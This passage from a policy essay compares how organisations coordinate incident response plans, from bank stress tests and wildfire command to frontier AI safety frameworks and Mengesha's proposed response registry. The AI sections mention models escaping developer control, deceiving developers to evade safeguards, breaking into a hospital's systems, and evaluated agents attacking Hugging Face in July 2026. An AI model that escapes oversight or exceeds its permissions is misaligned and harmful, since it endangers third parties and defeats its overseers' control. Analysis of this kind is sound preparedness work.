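Exercises are much better at informing firms than at changing their incentives. Firms take part in the Bank's stress test voluntarily, then identify their own lessons and decide what to fix. A firm that learns its plan mainly hurts others can therefore choose not to fix it.

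### Assigned responsibilities

Once an exercise has revealed a gap, somebody has to fill it. Planners can name one owner for a gap like the missing siren, and publish an order of priority for scarce help, such as the nursing homes' vehicles.

British finance assigns some tasks to particular organisations, such as joint communications, which UK Finance runs. The Sector Response Framework sets out how firms and government connect during an incident too large for one firm to manage, and a separate framework coordinates the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority. Oakes considers the sector framework one of CMORG's most effective tools because early notice can stop a local disruption from spreading. That is plausible, but she gives no example of it happening.

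The Financial Policy Committee sets an end-of-day deadline for critical payments, which specifies an outcome rather than a task. It expects the relevant firms to take account of the deadline when they set their own limits on disruption, so every firm in a payment chain can plan around the same time.

If restoring a service in time would be harmful or impossible, the committee's exception applies, and firms should limit the damage in other ways that they have planned and tested beforehand. The Bank of England gives the example of a bank offering an overdraft to a customer whose wages haven't arrived because a payment system has stopped.

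The exception is sensible, but it reopens the question that the deadline had settled. Suppose corrupted data reach six banks at noon. Three decide that rushing would be dangerous and offer overdrafts, while the other three rush to meet the deadline and send payments that the first three can't process. All six could defend their decisions. Firms differed widely in 2018 over when to suspend a service, so they probably need an agreed way to decide when the exception applies.

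Assignments also fail when those responsible lack the means to carry them out. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, state and local governments did not have enough vehicles. And planners cannot assign responsibility for a danger that nobody has thought of.

### The record of the Incident Command System

A single command can deal with unforeseen problems because someone has authority to decide on the spot. Under the Incident Command System, which Californian fire agencies developed in the 1970s, one commander sets the objectives, and sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance report to that person. If several agencies have legal authority over an incident, their leaders form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives. Requests for crews and engines go through one queue, so when there aren't enough, somebody can compare the requests and decide who goes without.

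In 2003 the US president ordered the creation of a national incident management system, which has the Incident Command System at its core. From 2005, states and cities had to adopt the national system to qualify for federal preparedness grants. The policy was based on the assumption that the Incident Command System, which was designed for wildfires, would work for almost any kind of incident.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) studied nine disasters to which the federal government had sent urban search and rescue teams. The Incident Command System worked best when its users already formed a community, when their tasks were routine, and when few new groups or improvised ways of working appeared. They concluded that it was a partial solution and that the National Incident Management System (NIMS) would probably not succeed as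 intended.

These conditions tend not to hold in large disasters. Neighbours start digging before the first fire engine arrives, churches open shelters, and companies send lorries without being asked. A commander can't give orders to these people, and may do harm by treating them as a nuisance, because they are often the first to reach survivors.

In 2001 the management researchers Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts published a more favorable study of the system, based on a large Californian fire department that used it. Commanders there could rapidly expand or rearrange the structure as a fire changed, and they let experienced crews depart from standard procedures within limits. Central command could therefore be flexible, at least among professionals who had trained together.

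The response to the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 fits both studies. The 9/11 Commission judged the response generally effective and attributed this partly to the command system and partly to trust between local responders, many of whom had worked and trained together before. It also noted that the incident was simpler than the one in New York.

This is fair evidence that the system helps people who are ready to use it, but much weaker evidence that imposing it on strangers will help them. Agencies that adopt it seriously also tend to train together, and it is hard to separate the two effects in case studies.

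### What gets lost on the way up

Even a commander whom everybody obeys may not know enough about local conditions. Suppose the ideal speed for each of the two pipeline companies' valves varies with conditions that only the engineers at that end can see. The two ideals vary independently around the same average, each with a variance of 1, and matching counts as much as local fit (*k* = 1). A control room that decides for both companies tries to minimise their combined loss.

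| Who decides | Which ideals they know | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | Both | 0.80 |
| Companies | Their own and each other's | 0.89 |
| Companies | Only their own | 1.50 |
| Control room | Neither | 2.00 |

The fully informed control room does best because it takes into account the harm that each company's choice does to the other. The uninformed one does worst because it can only leave both valves at the average speed, so they match each other perfectly but suit neither end.

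Real reports fall in between. If reports to the control room capture the same share of the variation as reports between the companies, the control room does better only when that share is above about 85%. When matching matters ten times as much (*k* = 10), this threshold falls to about 43%.

In the model of Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, managers have a reason to exaggerate in their reports to headquarters, so decisions made there fit local conditions somewhat less well. When managers care mainly about their own divisions, headquarters still does better once matching the divisions' decisions matters enough, because managers deciding separately would neglect the harm they do to each other. But if managers give the other division at least about 40% of the weight in their decisions, headquarters no longer does better, however much matching matters. Such managers still favor their own divisions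 slightly, but they use everything they know about local conditions.

By this argument, a central decision is most useful when plans are closely linked and their owners are selfish, provided that the centre can find out what it needs to know. This is hard during an incident, when reports are late and the people who could write them are busy. In the model, headquarters also has time to listen and no interests of its own, and most real headquarters fall short of that.

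### The case for leaving plans separate

All five arrangements take staff and time. The organisers of the 2018 exercise spent many months preparing for a single day, and the people who attend such exercises are often those who would otherwise be improving their own organisation's plan. Coordination can't replace that work. In a 2026 speech, *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, Oakes argues that the system has no chance unless each firm takes responsibility for its own resilience.

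Separate plans are also easier to change. Suppose ten organisations must all approve any change to a joint plan, and each independently has an 80% chance of approving it within a month. The chance that all ten approve it within the month is about 11%. In that time, an organisation with its own plan could have made the change and started to learn whether it worked.

The best argument for separate plans is that they are less likely to share a mistake. In July 2024 a flawed update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused IT failures around the world, as Adeney and colleagues recall. Organisations that used a different product still had working computers, even if some of their suppliers didn't. The Bank of England warns that firms with common technology may also respond to an incident in the same way and make it worse. In November 2026 it reported that common technologies and providers were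 making the financial system more interconnected.

A shared plan can be less likely to fail than any plan it replaces and still leave a region at greater risk. Suppose ten hospitals each write a plan for losing their computers, and each plan has an independent 10% chance of failing. A joint team could write a plan with only a 4% chance of failing, but it would fail in all ten hospitals at once. If the region can cope with up to three failures, it would be overwhelmed 1.3% of the time with separate plans and 4% of the time with the joint plan. If it can cope with only two, the figure for separate plans rises to 7%, so the joint plan is safer.

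Organisations can get some of both benefits by standardising only what passes between them. The ten hospitals need the same format for transferring patient records but can use different backup software.

### What competition law allows

Rivals who want to coordinate also have to consider competition law. In Britain, the European Union and the United States, competitors may break the law by exchanging information that makes it easier to avoid competing, especially their future prices or output. A response plan can contain such information, including which customers a supplier would serve first in a shortage, how much stock it holds, or what it would charge for emergency work.

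British law can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers if it restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. Firms usually have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. A cautious lawyer may advise against a useful meeting, especially if the client would risk a fine for something that mostly benefits other people.

Governments have sometimes had to relax competition law during an emergency so that firms could work together. The British government did this in March 2020 to let supermarkets share data on stock levels and pool delivery vans and staff. It did something similar for fuel companies in September 2021, when panic buying emptied petrol stations. Both measures helped firms improvise a joint response, but came too late for them to rehearse one.

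American law is more settled for cyber-attacks. In 2014 the two federal competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. A 2015 law explicitly exempted firms from antitrust law when they share signs of an attack and defensive measures, though Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. The exemption doesn't allow rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, so firms may tell each other what an attack looks like but should be far more careful about agreeing who will serve which customers during an attack.

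An independent body can sometimes avoid the problem by collecting the plans and publishing only totals. The Bank of England did roughly this in its market exercise, so fund managers could learn that banks would refuse most requests for extra repo without learning which bank would refuse them. Totals are enough to show that the plans can't all be carried out together. They are much less useful for fixing incompatible protocols, because an engineer can't match a neighbour's setting using an industry average. But technical settings are usually less sensitive than prices, so firms can often share them directly.

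### When coordination is worth its cost

An arrangement is worth having if

*p* × *L* × *e* > *c* + *a*

where *p* is the chance that the plans will be in use together in a given year, *L* is the loss that their poor fit would then cause to everyone affected, and *e* is the share of that loss that the arrangement would prevent. On the other side, *c* is the yearly cost in staff and time, and *a* is the expected yearly cost of poorer local fit, slower changes and shared mistakes.

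Planners should apply the test to each arrangement in turn, allowing for the losses that the others already prevent. Suppose a clash between two plans causes an expected loss of £100,000 a year. Exchanging the plans would cost £5,000 and halve the loss. A joint exercise would cost £40,000 and halve whatever loss remained. The exercise would be worth holding on its own, because it would save £50,000. After the exchange it would save only £25,000, so the organisations should skip it unless they suspect that the documents leave out something important.

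Coordinating plans brings the most benefit when one event sets off several of them and a mismatch between them does much more damage than a poor fit to local conditions. It takes the least effort when circumstances change slowly, so that agreements stay up to date, and when organisations know in advance whom they will have to work with. A hospital and a water company on the same power grid meet all of these conditions. Two agencies that share no dangers or resources can usually plan separately.

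The test includes everyone's losses, not just those of the plans' owners. If outsiders bear most of *L*, the owners may refuse an arrangement that easily passes the test unless somebody pays them or requires them to take part.

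## Response plans for AI incidents

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Mengesha argues that these frameworks focus on prevention. They cover what a developer will do if it finds that a model is dangerous, but not how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together after a model had done harm.

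Mengesha argues that even 99% reliable prevention will sometimes fail, so preparing for failure may now be the better use of extra effort, though he doesn't want less prevention. If developers face 100 separate dangers and have a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. That makes some preparation worthwhile, but how much depends on how far a good response could limit the harm, and there is little evidence about that yet.

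He also points out that some incidents would fall between the frameworks' categories. One of his examples is a cyber-attack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. Another is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.

Mengesha blames the neglect mostly on incentives. A developer pays to keep staff and equipment on standby, but the benefits spread across society, as with the drill that none of the ten organisations would pay for. Publishing a detailed plan also leaves a company less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. If he is right, his main proposal, a way for organisations to share their plans with each other, will not be enough to make them prepare.

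### A citation about failing banks

Mengesha also claims that organisations that each optimise their own response plans may duplicate effort, create incompatible protocols or leave gaps. For this he cites a 2010 article by Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia about how bank failures spread. Gai and Kapadia set out the model in an earlier version, *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008).

In the model, banks lend to each other at random. When a bank fails, every bank that lent to it loses the whole loan. A lender fails in turn if its losses exceed its capital, which is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. If a bank spreads its lending evenly over *j* other banks, the failure of one borrower is enough to bring it down when

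*K* < *A*/*j*

where *K* is its capital and *A* is the total it has lent to other banks. Suppose *A* is 20% of the bank's assets and *K* is 4%. A bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets when one fails, so it fails too. A bank with six borrowers loses 3.3% and survives, but the failure of a second borrower would finish it.

More links between banks make contagion rarer but more widespread. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, the chance of contagion peaked at about 80%, when banks averaged three to four borrowers. When they averaged more than eight, contagion broke out in at most five of 1,000 runs, but every bank failed each time.

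The banks in Gai and Kapadia's model have no response plans. Gai and Kapadia point out that the banks have no choice over whether they default, and the banks don't choose their links either. Because the model includes no choices, it can't show that choosing separately leads to duplication, clashes or gaps. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), describes the same subject.

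The model does support the more general point that a system's past resilience is a poor guide to its future safety. Mengesha's specific claim is still plausible, but for other reasons. The covering game, the pipeline valves and the volunteer's dilemma show how separate choices can produce duplicated effort, clashes and gaps, and the data centres in Virginia are a real case of clashing settings.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

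Most frameworks fit Mengesha's description. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. It reports that nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, eight set conditions for halting its development, and all twelve describe safeguards for released models. A joint response to incidents is not among the nine elements compared. But METR was looking for what the policies had in common, so it could have left out a plan that only one or two companies had.

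Three leading developers have since revised or added to their policies. The current versions include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements.

| Developer | Main triggers | What follows | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|
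| Anthropic | Four thresholds, covering two levels of help with weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | Safeguards it plans whatever rivals do, and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry | The public, through risk reports with some redactions |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", with "tracked" levels in some areas | Safety and security measures, some of them before a model reaches a critical level | Governments, if it judges that certain conditions hold |
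| OpenAI | Tiers of risk from cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level | Authorities, when the law requires a report, and others when it thinks this advisable |

Developers' triggers are hard to compare. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two developers could therefore test equally capable models and honestly disagree about whether either had crossed a threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed a published threshold.

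According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind "aims to" share information with governments if it assesses that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. The company makes each of those judgments itself, and a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

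Mengesha cites OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but a newer OpenAI framework is a partial exception to Mengesha's claim. The newer framework describes an incident response plan under which OpenAI's teams look for possible incidents, rate their severity, contain them, investigate the causes and check whether they must report them. But the plan, as described, mainly coordinates teams inside OpenAI. The description doesn't cover what OpenAI would need from a cloud company, or what it would do if a rival had the same problem.

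A developer can also warn others before any incident. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The quick warning gave other organisations a reason to check their defences, but it is less useful to a planner who needs to know what OpenAI would do if somebody misused the model.

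### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

Some frameworks make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's.

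In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's current policy separates the safeguards it expects to maintain whatever other companies do from the stricter ones it recommends for everyone. It has made some commitments to follow the stricter ones, but only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it.

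The change may have been smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar commitments.

A simple game shows what such clauses can do. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep or relax their safeguards. Each cell lists A's result, then B's, then the total.

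| | B holds | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| A relaxes | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If B holds, A does better by holding (3 against 2). If B relaxes, A does better by relaxing (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so there are two equilibria, one where both hold and one where both relax. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A puts the chance that B will hold at *p*, it expects 3*p* from holding and

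2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

from relaxing, so it should hold only if *p* is above one half.

A clause about rivals can raise or lower *p*. It can reassure B that A will hold as long as B does, but it can also suggest that A expects to relax soon, or make relaxing seem acceptable. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice.

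A developer may also relax its safeguards because it wrongly believes the other has done so. Suppose each developer reviews the other's safeguards every three months, has a 5% chance of making this mistake, and then relaxes for good. After ten reviews, the chance that at least one has relaxed by mistake is about 64%, and the other will then have a real reason to follow. If careful checking cut the error rate to 1%, the chance would fall to 18%. A promise to confirm the facts first and a way to restore the safeguards afterwards are therefore important parts of such a clause.

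The case for a clause is stronger if developers are tempted to relax their safeguards alone. Suppose relaxing alone brings 4 instead of 2. In a single round, each developer would then relax whatever it expected the other to do, so confidence in the other wouldn't help. But over four quarters, each developer gets 12 if both keep their safeguards. A developer that relaxes gets 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 if its rival notices and responds after one quarter, so the threat of a response should deter it. If the rival takes three quarters to notice, the developer gets 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13, and the threat fails. The threat therefore works only if developers can see each other's safeguards.

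These payoffs leave out the public, who would suffer much of the harm in a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Safeguards on one model add little if criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model.

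But each developer might also lose control of its own model. Suppose the chance of this is 2% with safeguards and 10% without, independently for each developer. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, the chance that at least one of the two loses control is 11.8% if the other keeps its safeguards and 19% if it relaxes them too. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might therefore let it relax some safeguards against misuse, but not its safeguards against loss of control.

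### One invented incident under three sets of rules

Incident-reporting laws could fill part of the gap Mengesha describes, because they require developers to tell somebody when prevention fails. Suppose a Californian developer discovers on 7 December 2026 that one of its models has broken into a German hospital group's computers and copied patient records. Nobody is hurt. The developer also sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

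| Rules | Must the developer report? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 22 December (15 days) | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because the act applies only from 1 January 2027 | None yet (72 hours from January) | The state's Department of Financial Services |
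| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 12 December (5 days) | The European AI Office |

A developer may have to report an incident to the EU but not to California. California's SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but most of its other categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in made possible by a badly configured control could fall outside every category.

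Suppose the hospital's systems fail on 14 December, a patient dies, and the developer learns of both that day. If the death resulted from a loss of control over the model, SB 53 requires a report by 29 December. If other patients are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU code allows ten days for a death but only two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the first European report could be due on 16 December. If this happened three weeks later, New York's 72-hour deadline could also apply. The hospital group would have to file its own cyber reports, which might overlap with the developer's.

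The code is voluntary. Developers who haven't signed it must still report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act if their models pose systemic risk as defined in the act, but they must report "without undue delay" rather than by these deadlines.

None of the three sets of rules requires the developer to tell the hospital group or other developers. California also keeps individual reports out of public records, and its office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. This is reasonable because a detailed report could help an attacker, but another developer whose model has the same weakness might not hear about it in time.

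The recipients must also be able to act on a report. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws assume a government can identify the model responsible, contain it and repair the damage, but do not specify who would do so. Two authorities could each receive a good report and wait for the other to act.

### Who knew what in July 2026

The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, which may be after the victim does. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Hugging Face learned of the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune's coverage give the dates of the attack and the events that followed.

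| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Counted from OpenAI's discovery, a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. (Whether the European or Californian rules covered this incident is a separate question.) OpenAI could have met either deadline and still reported to the authorities well after the attack had ended.

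The delay suggests that victims also need a way to notify developers. A victim knows it has been attacked, but developers hold the records that could show whether their models were involved. Without a common contact point, the victim must either ask each developer separately or wait for one to come forward. Developers might also neglect to check, since each could reasonably assume that the model was somebody else's. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, so it could pass on victims' enquiries, but SB 53 doesn't require the developers it contacts to search their records.

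The timeline is weak evidence about how well the companies cooperated, because public dates don't show who spoke to whom in private. They also can't show whether an earlier warning would have reduced the harm. A single incident that came to light can't show how often developers never connect their models with an attack.

### Mengesha's registry

As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which organisations would record in advance what they would do in particular kinds of incident.

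1. An independent panel, whose membership rotates, chooses a set of scenarios and describes the harm in each.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans in a standard format. Each plan states what would trigger it, what its owner would do and what resources its owner has set aside.
3. The public authority that runs the registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements. The scenarios could be widely available, while access to the plans could be limited to those who need them.
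4. Exercises and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need to change.

Suppose a stolen model is running on rented computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to switch the computers off within an hour. The cloud company plans to do this only on an official order. The responsible agency plans to issue an order once its own experts have identified the model, which takes three days. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they let the model run for three days. A reviewer with all three plans could see the delay at once.

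The reviewer would then need to find out why the plans don't fit. If the cloud company hadn't thought about how long an order would take, it could agree with the developer on what proof it would accept without an order. If it fears that a customer will sue, it needs legal protection more than it needs to see the other plans.

Mengesha would therefore attach consequences to the plans. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its declared trigger was met. A developer that would lose $50 million in sales by switching off a model would rather lose a $10 million bond. A $60 million bond would change that, but it would also give developers, who write their own triggers, a reason to make them vague or very unlikely to be met. The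 reviewers would have to be good at spotting such triggers.

Mengesha concedes several weaknesses. The scenarios might be too narrow to include an unexpected incident, or too numerous to prepare for. People might mistake filing a plan for being prepared. Organisations could file impressive plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out, as Alyeska arguably did in Alaska. Companies might press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, while officials might want more in order to expand their own responsibilities.

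He also accepts that nobody can guarantee compliance without enforcement, and that rivalry between countries makes a global registry unrealistic for now. He would start with one country, a pair of countries or a group of developers. The smallest useful version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. He argues for building an imperfect system soon rather than waiting for a perfect one, which is reasonable as long as it doesn't give people false confidence.

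He cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on uncertain thresholds as evidence that people cooperate less when they are unsure how others will respond. The experiment also gives a reason for caution about voluntary filing, because most groups failed once the threshold was uncertain enough, even though the players had seen each other's pledges. A registry of AI response plans could fail in the same way if nobody knows how much preparation is enough, so the exercises and the bonds may matter more than the filing.

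### What governments would need to be able to do

A registry collects what organisations plan to do, but all of them may lack some ability that the response needs. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to look for these gaps without predicting which incident will happen.

The researchers start with four classes of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber-attacks that use AI. For each class, they choose three either-or questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. The answers give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each. The method is meant to stop planners from preparing mostly for whichever danger is in the news. An earlier American set of 15 planning scenarios included 12 about terrorism.

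Next they list 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each ability and scenario, raters judge whether the ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how well it would work and how much it would harm others. A government can use the ratings to choose abilities that help in many scenarios or that it could not do without in the worst ones.

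The researchers tried the method on 13 of the 65 abilities and judged that a government could not improvise 12 of those 13 in time. Under most ways of setting priorities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. When the researchers counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, containing a deployed model ranked first and mobilising institutions scored almost nothing.

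In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so a government that lacks one of them might achieve very little, and improving its strongest ability would hardly help. Even if a government has all 12 and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, they all work at once only 28% of the time.

These findings are more illustration than evidence. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, at most two people rated each ability, and most of the judgments are still untested in a real crisis. Mengesha and colleagues say they don't hold strongly to the results. The method also doesn't set triggers, so a government would still have to decide when to act.

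Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to choose a lead institution for each class of crisis now, and to find out whether it already has working relationships with developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. Neither step requires anyone to predict the next incident or spend much money. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Covid pandemic, people built these relationships only after the crisis had begun.

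In 2025 the research institute RAND published one report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents and another that made the case for response plans and outlined how to start. Mengesha and colleagues consider this work deep but limited to one kind of crisis. That is fair, but the narrow focus is not necessarily a weakness. A fire service needs a detailed plan for chemical fires as well as a list of abilities useful in every fire. Mengesha and colleagues themselves rated governments least able to improvise in two classes of crisis, loss of control and concentration of power.

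Developers also have a shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That is a sensible place to begin, since a company gains little from a rival's security problem if it has the same one. But an agreement to share information doesn't settle who would act on it, and this one doesn't cover developers outside the forum.

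### Lessons from finance and infrastructure

Common terms for what organisations do should work well for AI incidents too. After the attack on ION, firms could mean three different things by "disconnecting". Similarly, a developer that says it has "paused" a model might have stopped training it, stopped selling access to it or stopped its own staff from using it. A cloud company or regulator needs to know which of these the developer has done.

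Common terms for incidents will be harder to agree on than common terms for actions. Mengesha gives the example of the international scale for nuclear events, which lets people in different countries interpret an accident quickly. But harm from AI often has less clear boundaries, because it may build up gradually in some groups of users or spread from computers to laboratories. So it may be easier to start with actions and add categories of incident later.

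Another lesson that carries over is to add up how much help all the plans expect from the same providers. Several developers might plan to call the same few security firms or ask the same cloud company for spare computers. A trusted body could find any shortages and publish only totals, as the Bank of England did with repo. But AI developers work in several countries and have no common supervisor with the Bank's access to information.

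Identical triggers can also cause trouble, as they threatened to do with Germany's solar panels. Suppose a hospital uses two AI services so that each can back up the other. If both developers suspend their services in response to the same warning sign, the hospital loses both at once. Developers should still agree on what the sign means, but restricting their services in stages, or warning customers who depend on both, might be safer.

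Speed makes some of the other lessons harder to apply. Mengesha argues that AI incidents may leave less time to respond and that learning from a series of serious ones could be unacceptable. If an incident unfolds in minutes, a report due several days later mainly helps people learn from it. The response would have to rely on arrangements agreed and tested beforehand, as the data centres' protection settings should have been.

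Joint exercises could provide some of that testing, but developers have reasons to hold back. An exercise on an unreleased model could reveal its capabilities to competitors, and disclosing weak safeguards could help attackers. Mengesha suggests giving participants different levels of access. Developers could also rehearse with an invented model, much as the clearing houses rehearsed the default of an imaginary member. That would protect secrets while testing who calls whom, what proof each organisation accepts and who has authority to switch something off. It would be less useful for testing technical details, such as whether one developer's method of containing a model works on another's.

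Rivalry is the greatest obstacle to coordination where safe behaviour is expensive. Public warnings did not prevent the larger data-centre losses of 2026, although the owners were not competing over who could stay connected most cheaply. AI developers who compete on speed have more to lose by holding back alone. Shared terms, contact points and exercises could still help them, because these cost little and don't require anyone to slow down. An agreement to suspend a profitable model would probably need outside verification and a penalty larger than the lost sales.
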